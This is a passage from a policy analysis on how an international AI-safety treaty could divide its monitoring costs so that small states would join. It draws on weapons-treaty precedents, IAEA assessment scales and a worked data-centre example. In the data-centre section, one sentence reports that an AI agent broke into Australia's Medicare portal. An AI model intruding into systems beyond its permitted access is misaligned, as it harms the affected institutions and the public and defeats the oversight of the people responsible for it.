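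States already pay for other treaties in this way. The *Core Programme Budget of the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025) lists 2025 charges of $183 for Belize, $1,100 for Moldova, $6,415 for Iceland and about $3.1 million for China. China pays 22% of the total, which is therefore about $14 million. A $566 million budget would be forty times as large, so Belize would owe about $7,400 if the percentages stayed the same.

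Some treaties charge poorer members nothing. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fund to help developing countries comply. Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados and Benin paid nothing into it from 1994 to 1996, according to a table published by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties. Argentina and Algeria also paid nothing, because the exemption covered developing countries of any size. The nuclear agency's shielding arrangement is a milder form of the same relief.

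### Why large states tend to carry more of the load

If members don't agree on a common budget, each state will decide for itself what to spend on monitoring. Economic theory predicts that large states will then pay most of the cost.

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser sought to explain why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than most of its NATO allies did. If defence deters an attack on the whole alliance, each member benefits from what the others spend. A large country has more to protect, so it keeps spending after a small one would have stopped. The small country is already protected by that spending, so it adds little.

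Suppose two states share the benefits of monitoring but have no common budget. When they spend M million dollars together, one more dollar of monitoring is worth 200/M dollars to the large state and 2/M dollars to the small one. The large state keeps spending until another dollar brings it only a dollar of benefit, which happens at M = 200. At that level, another dollar is worth one cent to the small state, so it spends nothing but still receives about 1% of the benefit. In Olson and Zeckhauser's fuller model, small allies usually spend something, but a smaller share of their income than large allies do.

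Total spending is also too low. With ten states like the large one, each extra dollar would leave the group better off until M reached 2,000. But each state counts only its own benefit, so they would stop at 200.

Olson and Zeckhauser checked their theory against NATO figures for 1964 and found that countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. They did not find this pattern in the shared installations that NATO members paid for in agreed percentages. One of their remedies was for allies to split the cost of each additional unit of defence. In the example with two states, if the large one pays 200/202 of every dollar and the small one pays 2/202, each wants total spending of exactly $202 million, which is also the best level for the two together. A scale of assessments divides costs in roughly this way if members' benefits are proportional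 to their incomes.

Critics replied that military spending also brings benefits that a country keeps for itself, a point Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou made early on in *Sharing the Defence Burden Among Western Allies* (1967). Portugal, for example, spent heavily in the 1960s on wars to keep its African colonies, which did nothing to protect Norway. When the same spending produces both shared and private benefits, economists call them joint products. The more a country gains privately, the less it can rely on its allies' spending. Todd Sandler and John Forbes argued in *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (1980) that the link between a country's size and its military effort weakened after NATO began to rely less on the American nuclear threat and more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the places where they are stationed.

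Later tests have cast doubt on the original theory. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer's *Free-riding in Alliances* (2015) examined how NATO members' spending responded to American and Soviet spending. It found that free-riding was common among the smaller allies but did not clearly depend on how small they were. Joshua Alley's *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021) examined alliances from 1919 to 2007 and found little evidence that members with greater economic weight made a greater military effort.

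In some respects, monitoring for an AI treaty would fit the original theory better than defence does. Troops stationed in one country do little for an ally a thousand kilometres away, but a report on a data centre is useful to every member. But satellites and intercepted communications are clearly joint products, since the United States and China already use them to watch each other's armed forces. On either argument, the largest states would probably do most of the remote monitoring even if no treaty required it.

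None of this suggests that large members would overcharge small ones. If Olson and Zeckhauser are right, being small is an advantage in an alliance because someone else has a stronger reason to pay. According to their critics, small states do spend money when they get something for themselves, which is hardly a reason to refuse to join. Under the theory, a small state would stay out because it gets protection for free, not because membership is too expensive, and the two explanations lead to different policies. Lower dues should bring in small states that cannot afford to join. If they are free-riding instead, they are avoiding the burdens of membership, and once dues are close to zero, the only burdens left are the work and restrictions they would face at home.

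### What the two draft treaties would charge

The MIRI team's worry about small countries seems inconsistent with the draft treaty by its colleagues Scher et al. Under Article III, only members of the Executive Council pay into the regular budget, on a scale the Council decides. MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China. If they split the assumed $566 million equally, each would pay $283 million, slightly less than the $301 million BIS requested for enforcement for 2027. Every other member would pay nothing, whether a small country like Moldova or a large one like Germany.

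Small members would not have to contribute intelligence either. Under Article X, parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI activities in non-party countries and to support other members' satellites and signals interception. The article does require each party to use the national technical means "at its disposal" to check that other parties comply, but a country without satellites has nothing to use. Under Article I, members are to assist reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-party states, or at least not impede them, so a small state could comply by not interfering.

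Under this draft, small states would not bear the monitoring cost that the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects to deter them from joining. The team's claim would hold for a treaty that split the cost equally while it had few members, or that expected every member to run its own intelligence service, but this draft does neither.

Some costs of membership would remain. Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency that keeps in touch with AI researchers, penalises banned work and handles accidental discoveries securely. Under Article VIII, each party also provides a representative to the division that oversees research restrictions. The draft does not fund the agency or the representative from the common budget. Employing one suitable official would probably cost a country like Moldova more than its annual dues under a UN-type scale with 150 members.

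An earlier draft, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the cost more widely. Article III of that draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, to which all parties would contribute on a scale derived from the UN's. The Executive Council would set the minimum and maximum rates. Article X has the same wording on non-parties as the later draft, so neither treaty would require small members to help monitor non-parties.

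The earlier draft does not set the minimum share, which matters a good deal to the smallest states. At the UN's present minimum of 0.001%, Belize would owe $5,660 of a $566 million budget, before any increase for missing members. If the Council chose 0.01%, the UN's minimum until 1998, Belize would owe $56,600. A minimum of 0.5% would cost it $2.8 million and bring back most of the problems of equal shares. A small state negotiating this treaty should ask for the minimum to be written into the text.

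The earlier draft would give a small state a say in the agency's budget in return for its dues. A Council of 15 states would recommend the budget, and a Conference of the Parties would adopt it, with one vote per party. If every UN member joined and paid at its present UN rate, the 97 states with the lowest rates would hold a majority of the votes but together pay less than 0.5% of the bill. Large contributors would be unlikely to accept that without some safeguard. The later draft avoids the problem by having the Council's members pay the bill and control the budget. Under that draft, Moldova would save perhaps $17,000 a year but lose its vote on the budget.

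## Finding out why a small state hesitates

A small state's dues would be trivial under most ways of dividing the cost, but its government may still say it cannot afford to join. That can mean several things, and the best record of what officials mean when they say it comes from the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. The BWC has no inspectors and costs members almost nothing, yet dozens of small and poor countries stayed outside it for decades.

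*Building a Global Ban* (2009) collects governments' reasons for not joining the biological weapons treaty. It was published by the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a Geneva campaign group whose staff had spent two years encouraging governments to join, with money from the European Union. They sorted the reasons into five groups: officials had not heard of the treaty, misunderstood it, lacked the resources, had more urgent business, or were held up by elections and political upheaval. Financial cost was one of the obstacles that officials mentioned most often, even though the chairman of the treaty's meetings had circulated a note in 2007 telling non-members that joining was free and that there was no annual charge. They were mostly worried about the cost of employing lawyers to draft a law, officials to complete the yearly declaration, and border staff to enforce the ban.

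An organisation that runs awareness seminars has some incentive to conclude that governments lack awareness. But the distinction between dues and staff is useful, because a negotiator who hears "cost" may offer a discount on dues when the obstacle is staff.

### Seven reasons and how to test them

A negotiator can look at which ministry objects, how the state has treated similar treaties, and which offer changes its position.

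| Reason | Evidence that would point to it | Offer that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | The finance ministry objects; the state joins free treaties and avoids those that charge | Waive the dues |
| Staff and lawyers | The cabinet agrees but the bill is stuck; the state belongs to similar treaties and files no reports | Lend a legal drafter and pay for an official |
| Dependence on other states' intelligence | Officials ask who produces the findings and who can check them | Give the state access to the evidence |
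| Fear of retaliation by a large non-party | Private support but public silence; heavy trade with that country or large debts to it | Let the state join together with its neighbours |
| Loss of investment or AI access | The trade ministry or a data-centre owner objects; officials ask for exemptions | Guarantee chips or computing time |
| No vote on decisions | A state with plenty of lawyers objects to the text | Offer a vote or a seat |
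| Low priority | The government raises no objection, sends no reply and has nobody in charge | Send a visitor, or ask a neighbour's minister to call |

A government's response to an offer of help is better evidence of why it hesitates than the reason it gives, because "we lack capacity" can also be a polite refusal. If someone lends the government a lawyer and the bill still doesn't advance, the shortage of lawyers was at most part of the problem. The BioWeapons Prevention Project found that many countries had several reasons at once. When two obstacles are each enough to block a decision, removing only one changes nothing, so a negotiator who makes offers one at a time may wrongly rule out both. If two separate offers fail, it is worth making them again together.

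Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, once put its worry about dues in writing. Britain had ratified the BWC in 1975 on behalf of its colonies, including the islands that became Tuvalu. After independence in 1978, Tuvalu told the United Nations that it would generally continue Britain's treaties, but would not be bound by any that created an international organisation and required Tuvalu to pay. The BWC created no organisation, so the exception did not apply. But Tuvalu left the BWC off a list of its relevant treaties in 2007 and formally joined only in 2024. Its worry about dues therefore does not explain why it took so long to join.

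South Africa is the best example of a state that objected to how decisions were made. It had more laws on dangerous materials than any of its neighbours and had taken an active part in BWC meetings for over a decade. When the UN Security Council ordered every state to pass laws against the spread of such weapons, South Africa complied. But it warned that governments would be concerned if the Council took on powers to legislate for the whole world, and a grant for legal drafting would not have addressed that concern.

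### Who stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention

The treaty's officials regularly report on how close non-members are to joining. The table compares their counts for 2007 and 2024. The 2007 counts come from the chairman's report, which the BioWeapons Prevention Project summarises, and the 2024 counts come from the United Nations' *Report on universalization activities* (2024).

| Situation of non-members | 2007 | 2024 |
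|---|---|---|
| Process well advanced | 5 | 2 |
| Process started | 8 | 1 |
| Waiting for information or help (in 2024, also "other priorities") | 12 | 4 |
| No action expected soon | 3 | 3 |
| No information | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **36** | **10** |

Nearly all the movement came from states that had never refused. The UN expected no action in 2024 from three states, Egypt, Israel and Syria, which have regional enemies and security reasons for staying out. The four in the waiting group were Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti and Somalia. The UN's label for that group combines a need for help with a lack of interest, and a negotiator needs to separate the two.

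By April 2026 eight states remained outside the Biological Weapons Convention. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), estimates what each would pay. Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia would each owe $21 a year, Chad $64 and Haiti $128. Dues cannot be keeping these five out, unless their officials have never seen the figures.

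Members' obligations are a greater burden than the fees, though still light for an arms-control treaty. A member has to ban biological weapons in its own law. Members have also agreed to submit a declaration by 15 April each year on laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and similar matters, and review conferences have encouraged each one to name a contact official. A very small government has to fit even this work around its other priorities. Tim Caughley, who wrote the BioWeapons Prevention Project's chapter on the Pacific, noted that some island states may have to pass the law before they can join, and that a treaty bill must then wait its turn in parliament. Tanzania's government could not settle which department should be responsible. Comoros took the failure to send it enough paper copies of the treaty as a sign that existing members did not think it important.

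About 26 of the 32 non-members in 2009 (80%) were least developed countries, poor landlocked countries or small island states. Poverty and small size made a state more likely to be outside, but roughly 90 UN members belonged to at least one of these groups, so more than 60 of them had joined. Andorra, which is tiny but rich, did not join until 2015.

The latest four states to join were all small or poor, and each received personal attention before joining. Tuvalu sent officials to a workshop in Brisbane in January 2024 and joined in June. Micronesia missed the workshop, had an online briefing at the end of February and joined in July, more than fifty years after the treaty opened for signature. If a single briefing was enough to persuade Micronesia, the obstacle was probably low priority or lack of information, although American diplomats had also been in touch. CBW Events (2025) dates the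 accession of Comoros to 14 February 2025 and that of Kiribati to 20 May. Comoros took longer, as a parliamentary visit took place in March 2023, the National Assembly approved accession in July 2024, and the government took nearly seven more months to deposit the paperwork.

The UN credits its own outreach for getting Tuvalu and Micronesia to join, but there is no comparison group of similar states that received no outreach. Outreach has also failed. UNODA's *Parliamentarians from African States not party to the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes a Geneva seminar for members of parliament from Chad, Comoros, Djibouti, Egypt and Somalia, held days before Comoros joined. Comoros's parliament had approved the treaty before the seminar, and fourteen months later none of the other four states had joined. Chad had also hosted a UN visit in February 2024. Either the help did not match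 what these four governments lacked, or joining still did not matter enough to them.

### Whether inspections put small states off

Small states joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) more readily than the BWC, even though the CWC demands more of its members, which suggests that inspections and paperwork did not keep them away. The CWC has inspectors, compulsory declarations and a permanent organisation in The Hague, and it requires each member to set up a national authority. The BWC requires none of these. Yet in early 2009 the CWC had 186 members after 12 years in force, while the BWC had 163 after 34. In November 2008, 25 states belonged to the CWC but not the BWC. Every island state in the Pacific Islands Forum belonged to the CWC, but half the Forum's full members were outside the BWC.

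A Cook Islands official, Myra Moeka'a, explained the difference at a seminar in Bangkok in 2006. Pacific governments worried far more about climate change and rising seas than about weapons of mass destruction. They were interested in the nuclear test ban treaty because France had tested weapons in the region. They joined the chemical treaty, in effect, because of peer pressure during an organised membership drive. The BWC had no such drive until 2006 and no permanent staff to run one. Some governments believed that belonging to the chemical treaty also covered them for the biological one.

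The comparison is imperfect because the CWC restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gives governments a reason to join that has nothing to do with staff or peer pressure. But any plausible AI agreement would restrict trade too, so in this respect the CWC is the closer precedent. The membership gap between the CWC and the BWC has since nearly closed. Trust & Verify (2025), a newsletter on arms-control verification, counted 193 members of the CWC, 190 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 189 of the BWC.

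Leaving out inspections can even make a treaty less attractive. In the BioWeapons Prevention Project's chapter on sub-Saharan Africa, Chandre Gould and Amelia du Rand argued that African states had little reason to invest in a ban that nobody could verify or enforce. At least one African state had worked hard to negotiate a verification system for the BWC, which the United States and others blocked in 2001. In Gould and du Rand's account, African governments saw no serious biological threat to themselves and had received little of the scientific cooperation that the treaty promised. Cutting the paperwork would not answer these complaints, because they concern what membership offers.

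The record suggests that small states will accept inspectors under an AI agreement if enough of their neighbours do and someone helps with the legal work. It is weaker evidence about states with something to inspect, because most Pacific islands have no chemical industry and were unlikely to host inspectors.

### Reporting under Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. The Council also asked each government to report on what it had done. Because the request applied to all states, whichever weapons treaties they had joined, a government's response is a rough test of whether it can do the work, separate from whether it wants to join a treaty.

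Gould and du Rand found that nine of 25 countries in eastern and southern Africa had reported under Resolution 1540 by 2008. All 25 had reported at least once under Resolution 1373, the counter-terrorism resolution that the Security Council passed just after the attacks of September 2001. These governments, with their small foreign ministries, could therefore report to the Council when they thought it mattered enough. They had three more years to report under the earlier resolution, and a report on weapons laws requires more specialised knowledge, but a minimal answer takes very little work. Namibia's report under 1540 filled less than a page and said that the country did not make such weapons and so could not help anyone obtain them.

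Size was a poor guide to who reported. Djibouti, with fewer than a million people, had sent in a report, and Ethiopia, with about 80 million, had not. Nor did reporting go with membership of the BWC:

| Countries in eastern and southern Africa, about 2008 | Number | Had reported under Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the BWC | 15 | 4 |
| Non-members of the BWC | 10 | 5 |

The sample counts against the idea that non-members stayed out because they were less able to do paperwork than neighbouring members, but it is too small to show that non-members were better at reporting.

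Lack of capacity showed up more clearly after states had joined. The table lists only two of the 15 BWC members in the sample as ever having filed one of the treaty's yearly declarations: South Africa, with 11, and Uganda, with one. A government that is short of staff can sign a treaty and then leave the work undone without immediate consequences. In an AI agreement, that could do more harm than joining late, because other members would assume that the country was keeping track of its chips.

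The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has never settled how much of the problem is lack of capacity. The 1540 Committee (2006) blamed slow progress on lack of capacity, different national priorities and lengthy procedures in ministries and parliaments, but did not weigh these causes against each other. In a Security Council debate recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru argued that reporting can be hard for small states, though only El Salvador among them is small. New Zealand, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, said more specifically that small states need help with people and resources.

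With time and repeated reminders, nearly every state reported. According to the 1540 Committee's *Review of the implementation of resolution 1540 (2004) for 2015*, 17 states had still not reported after 11 years, which means 91% of the UN's 193 members had. Three of the reports arrived in 2015, after special efforts to obtain them. The Council was still appealing to the remaining states in 2022, according to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*. However, a first report is a minimal requirement and provides little evidence that a country enforces its laws.

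### Small states and AI so far

Ten of the 20 countries that signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI have fewer than 10 million people, the limit for the Forum of Small States, an informal group of 108 countries at the UN. But population is a poor measure of the ability to pay. Singapore, Norway and Denmark are small but rich, and Kenya and Kazakhstan are neither small nor especially poor. Moldova has the smallest economy on the list that Finland's president published, at around $20 billion, and none of the UN's least developed countries signed at the launch. The signatures therefore provide very little information about the states most likely to find membership expensive.

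Signing also required little of governments, because the call is not binding (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Nick Moes, who runs the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, told Radio Generation that governments would now have to commit diplomatic, political and financial resources (*Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards*, 2026). None of the signatories has said how much it would pay.

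The signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and they want oversight that does not widen the gap in who benefits from AI. They did not ask for lower dues, but nobody had proposed any. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* adds that the country already has an AI Safety Institute that develops tests, so it could contribute to an agreement in a way that most small states could not. Singapore and Rwanda have also led work in the Forum of Small States on a guide to AI policy, which they published in 2024.

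Some governments decline to join declarations even when joining is free. At the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the closing principles, which were also non-binding. India, which did not sign the September call, is a large country, but smaller countries could easily share the worries described in The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). India has argued that AI governance must not freeze the present gap in capability, and the article warns that talks between the United States and China could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else. These are the objections about AI access and votes in the table above. The draft treaty described earlier would seem to confirm the objection about votes, because its council may consist of only the United States and China.

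A large majority of small states have backed talks on new rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to hold further consultations, with three against and 15 abstaining. Only 27 UN members did not vote in favour, so at least 81 of the 108 members of the Forum of Small States did. But a vote for consultations places no obligations on a government. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one military power can block a text that nearly all small states want.

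The treaty banning nuclear weapons is better evidence of small states' willingness, because it is legally binding. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and Guyana was one of three that ratified it on the first possible day. In October 2020, the United States urged governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. Within days it reached the 50 ratifications it needed, and it came into force in January 2021 with no nuclear-armed members. Pressure from a large country outside a treaty is evidently not always enough to keep small states out.

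The nuclear weapons ban requires little of most of its members, who promise not to acquire weapons they never had. It has no inspectorate of its own, and states that already accept inspections from the International Atomic Energy Agency only have to keep those arrangements. An AI agreement would likewise require little of a small country with no AI chips, but a country that earns money from a data centre would be giving something up.

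### A state with one data centre

A hypothetical small state has a $10 billion economy, no satellites and one large data centre, which a foreign company owns. The data centre has 20 megawatts of IT power. At the chip densities that Epoch AI reports for two large sites, it would contain between 9,600 and 24,000 H100-equivalents. That is at least 600 times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster, so inspectors would certainly visit it.

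Suppose the site brings the country $6 million a year in taxes, rent and local wages, and the five officials and lawyers needed to run the agreement at home cost $200,000. At the previous section's prices, dues on a UN-type scale come to $57,000 in a small coalition. The income from the site is 0.06% of the economy, staffing is 0.002% and the dues are less than 0.001%.

The value of staying out depends on whether the coalition controls the supply of chips. Suppose that it does, and that the chips already in the country remain useful for five years. Over ten years the state would earn $30 million from the site if it stayed out. If it joined and the owner remained, it would earn $60 million, less $2.57 million for staff and dues. Let p be the probability that the owner leaves as soon as the state joins. Joining then pays better if:

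60 × (1 − p) − 2.57 > 30

This is true when p is below about 46%. The coalition could raise that threshold to 47% by waiving the dues, or to 49% by paying for the five officials instead. Neither offer would matter to a government that expected the owner to leave, or to one confident that the owner would stay. A written commitment from the owner would be worth more than both.

The answer changes if the state can still buy chips after refusing to join, perhaps because the United States or China is outside the agreement and willing to sell. It would then earn the full $60 million by staying out, and could never earn more by joining. The state might still join at a loss because it feared the technology or wanted a say in the rules. So a negotiator needs to find out what the state's officials believe about future chip supplies before discussing dues.

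The value of p depends on who owns the data centre. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants members to forbid their companies from assisting banned research anywhere in the world. An owner based in a member state would therefore escape few restrictions by moving to a non-party, and would have trouble getting new chips there. An owner from a large non-party is freer to leave, and its home government may take up its case.

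That government could also threaten the state's trade. If exports make up 30% of the economy and a fifth of them go to the large non-party, those sales are worth $600 million a year. Losing 1% of them would cost exporters $6 million, as much as the data centre brings in, so even a small, quiet trade dispute could outweigh every other consideration. To find out whether a state has this worry, a negotiator would look for ministers who are friendly in private but refuse to be quoted, and who want to join on the same day as several neighbours.

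A state with no satellites has to rely on others to tell it what is happening, even on its own soil, though this does not add to its bill. Far richer countries have the same problem. An OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. The small state in this example probably could not tell whether someone renting its data centre was training a banned model. Membership would bring in inspectors who might find out, but it would also expose the state to accusations it could not independently rebut.

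In this state, a negotiator would do best to start with the trade ministry and the data centre's contract, then ask the justice ministry how long a bill would take and who would draft it. The finance ministry can come last, unless the coalition plans to split its costs equally. With ten members, an equal share would be $56.6 million a year, more than nine times what the data centre earns the country, and the state would be right to refuse. If nobody in any of the ministries has read the draft, the government has not yet made a decision, and a visit is the cheapest thing to try.

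## Choosing a formula for the common budget

A coalition that splits its costs equally will put off small states while it has few members, so it needs another formula. Two inspection bodies have used alternatives for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) charges its members mainly by national income. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections, does the same for most of its budget but sends a separate bill to any state whose chemical weapons it has to monitor.

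A good formula for an AI agreement would keep small members' contributions low, charge the states that create the monitoring work, raise more money as that work grows, and stay acceptable to the states that pay most. Neither body's formula does all four.

### How the nuclear agency works out a bill

The IAEA first divides its budget into safeguards and everything else. Safeguards, the inspections and other checks meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, account for €172.4 million of the 2026 budget. The rest, from reactor safety to cancer treatment, accounts for €266.6 million. Members pay partly in euros and partly in dollars, and these figures use the rate in the agency's own calculation, one dollar to the euro.

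Next, the IAEA turns each member's United Nations rate into a "base rate", following the steps in its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The highest UN rate, that of the United States, rises from 22% to 25%. The 21 members at the UN's minimum of 0.001% stay there. The agency multiplies all other rates by 0.962 so that the total is 100%.

Each member pays its base rate of the €266.6 million. For safeguards, the agency puts members into three classes:

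- 26 members, mostly states that joined after 2006, pay their base rate of the €172.4 million.
- 122 members still have the label "shielded". They pay either their full base rate or, in the poorest group, 88% of it.
- 32 mostly rich members, the "unshielded", divide whatever is left in proportion to their base rates. In 2026 that is €111.4 million.

The French edition, the IAEA's *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025), lists the result for every member in its tables. Sierra Leone is in the group that pays 88%, and the United States is unshielded.

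| 2026 | Sierra Leone | United States |
|---|---|---|
| UN rate | 0.001% | 22% |
| IAEA base rate | 0.001% | 25% |
| Share of everything except safeguards | €2,666 | €66,638,332 |
| Safeguards at the full base rate | €1,724 | €43,104,967 |
| Effect of shielding | −€207 | +€27,567 |
| **Total** | **€4,183** | **€109,770,866** |

The shielding discount saves Sierra Leone €207 a year. Its bill is small because under the UN scale it would owe only a few thousand euros with or without the discount. Of the 122 "shielded" members, 81 now pay their full base rate. The other 41 save a total of about €71,000, or 0.04% of the safeguards budget. Nearly half of that saving goes to Viet Nam, which is not on the UN's list of least developed countries.

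### How shielding grew and faded

Shielding, a discount on poorer members' share of safeguards costs, once mattered much more. Those costs rose sharply after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and developing countries complained that they were paying to inspect an industry that mostly belonged to rich ones. *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay, 2016) describes how the agency responded in 1971 by giving a discount to members whose income per head was less than a third of the average for the ten richest members. The richest members made up the difference.

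Most IAEA members qualified for relief. The list had 84 states in 1977, 11 more than the year before, and 74 after members revised the criteria in 1980. For most of these states, the safeguards bill stayed at the 1976 amount, so inflation reduced its real value every year.

A table in the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1990) shows that 36 members paid 98.5% of safeguards costs in 1984, though their base rates added up to 90.1%. All the other members together paid about $470,000 of a $32 million budget. The United States paid $8.8 million, which included a surcharge of 9% over what its base rate would have required. In 2026 that surcharge is less than 0.1%.

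The discount was a bigger problem for fairness than for the total budget. In 1983 members stopped updating the list of who qualified, and over the following decades some states on it became much richer. Findlay calculates that the discount saved its beneficiaries €6.1 million in 2015. Ten countries, including Saudi Arabia, received €4.3 million of this, with China gaining the most, followed by Brazil and Turkey.

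Members had already agreed to phase the discount out. When the phase-out began, the IAEA had 103 shielded members, three that were starting to lose the discount and 32 that had none. Mayhew and Kirsten explain in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* that members sorted the shielded states into four categories by income per head, with transition periods of 7, 12, 17 and 25 years. The first three periods ended in 2012, 2019 and 2024. China had the 17-year period, and its safeguards bill for 2026 is €33.2 million at its full base rate.

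An AI treaty could avoid most of this trouble by linking any discount to current income. In 1984 the United States proposed something similar for the IAEA. Members would have qualified if their income per head was below the UN's threshold for low-income relief, unless they were among the ten largest contributors. A state that outgrew the discount would have had five years to adjust. Under that rule, a country in China's position would have lost its relief as soon as it became one of the ten largest payers.

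### Why the agency does not charge by nuclear plants

In 1989 the IAEA's members set up a working group to find a lasting way to pay for safeguards. By May 1990 it had agreed on six principles. Every member has a right and a duty to contribute. Poorer members get relief according to their ability to pay, but may decline it. Specific criteria determine how much each member pays. The arrangement should last for a reasonable time and adjust to change. Members can pay for some activities voluntarily.

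The principles left open whether those criteria should include a state's nuclear industry as well as its income. Cuba, whose paper was the basis of the discussion, thought they could and listed possible measures: whether a state had nuclear weapons, how many nuclear power plants it ran, how much of its electricity came from them, what share of its facilities came under safeguards, and how many days inspectors spent there.

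Belgium instead wanted seven states to pay for any growth in the safeguards budget beyond inflation: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, and Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats. These states did not have to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. Belgium cited an agency staff estimate that full inspections there would cost another $75 million, when the whole safeguards programme was due to cost $57 million in 1991. Belgium added that, in its experience, every dollar the agency spent inspecting a country cost that country at least one dollar too. The exempt states were therefore saving at least $75 million, and Belgium thought they could afford to give some of it back.

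Italy proposed charging the growth to members that held seats on the agency's Board of Governors because of their advanced nuclear technology, except those that qualified for relief. It argued that these states gained the most from nuclear energy.

None of these ideas replaced ability to pay, partly because no measure of nuclear activity gives a result most people would call fair. In Findlay's tests of two measures, Germany, Spain and Britain would pay too little if states were charged by the share of their own electricity that came from nuclear power, and too much if they were charged by their share of the world's nuclear electricity. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, so it would have owed nothing under a charge based on output, although inspectors still had to check the reactors. Australia has no nuclear power plants but exports uranium, and safeguards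 in the countries that buy it protect that trade.

A charge based on the cost of safeguards would have favoured the recognised nuclear-weapon states, which accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. China could build more reactors than any other country and still pay little, while South Korea and Japan paid in full. Findlay also expects developing countries to see any such charge as a tax on technology they have a right to use.

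The agency's rules also favoured charging by income. Under its statute, the scale of contributions should follow UN principles, which are based on ability to pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions*, budget decisions need a two-thirds majority both on the Board and among the full membership. The Board has 35 members, so 12 votes can block a decision. It reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The states that would have paid more under a plant charge probably had enough votes to block it.

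Enough money was always available. Shea (2006), in *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, calculated that a 1% charge on the cost of generating nuclear power would raise $700 million a year in the United States alone, nearly six times what the IAEA then spent on verifying the NPT worldwide. Findlay similarly estimates that a worldwide charge of 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour of nuclear power would have raised $360 million in 2014.

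### Small quantities protocols

Besides paying dues, a small state under safeguards has to keep records, file reports and receive inspectors. Since the 1970s the IAEA has let states with little or no nuclear material add a small quantities protocol to their safeguards agreements. The protocol suspends most of these duties, and around 100 states have one. To qualify, a state has to stay below certain limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium.

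In its original form, the protocol gave the agency very little information. A state did not have to report what material it had, and inspectors could not make routine visits to check, so the agency relied on the state's word that it qualified. A state that decided to build a reactor did not have to tell the agency until six months before nuclear material arrived. The limits still allowed a state to hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, which the agency treats as roughly the amount from which a state could make one nuclear weapon.

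The Board revised the protocol in September 2005, a few months after it had approved one for Saudi Arabia. Under the new text, a state must submit an initial report of its nuclear material, inform the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and allow inspections. A state that has or plans a facility cannot use the protocol. But the Board could not impose the new text on states that had signed the old one. Most, but not all, have since accepted it. Saudi Arabia kept the original terms until the end of 2024, when it had nearly finished its first research reactor.

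An AI agreement could offer a similar exemption to members with no cluster above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The nuclear experience suggests three conditions: the state declares its chips when it joins, reports any plan for a data centre at the time of the planning decision, and allows occasional visits. Early notice is important because the building would be nearly finished six months before the chips arrived.

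This would be cheap. If 80 members qualified and inspectors visited each of them once every five years, the 16 visits a year would cost between $80,000 and $160,000 in total, based on the cost of an American end-use check. The exemption would also need an expiry date or a review clause, so that members could lower the limit as training became more efficient. The IAEA has spent two decades asking states to give up the old terms of its own exemption.

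### The chemical weapons rule

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members share the OPCW's general budget according to the UN scale of assessments, adjusted for differences in membership. But a state that has chemical weapons must pay to destroy them and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, pay the OPCW's costs of verifying their storage and destruction. The same applies to factories that made the weapons. The general budget covers inspections of ordinary chemical plants, so a small country with one fertiliser or pesticide factory doesn't pay separately for each inspection.

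The rule suited how the work was distributed. Eight members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in all, and more than 90% of that belonged to Russia and the United States. For years, inspectors spent most of their working days watching destruction plants, many of which ran around the clock.

However, possessors paid only modest sums for inspections. The OPCW's yearly budget was around €70 million in the 2010s, and reimbursements made up only a few million of it, because they covered direct costs such as inspectors' pay and travel but not most headquarters costs. Destroying the weapons cost far more, and the United States alone spent tens of billions of dollars on it.

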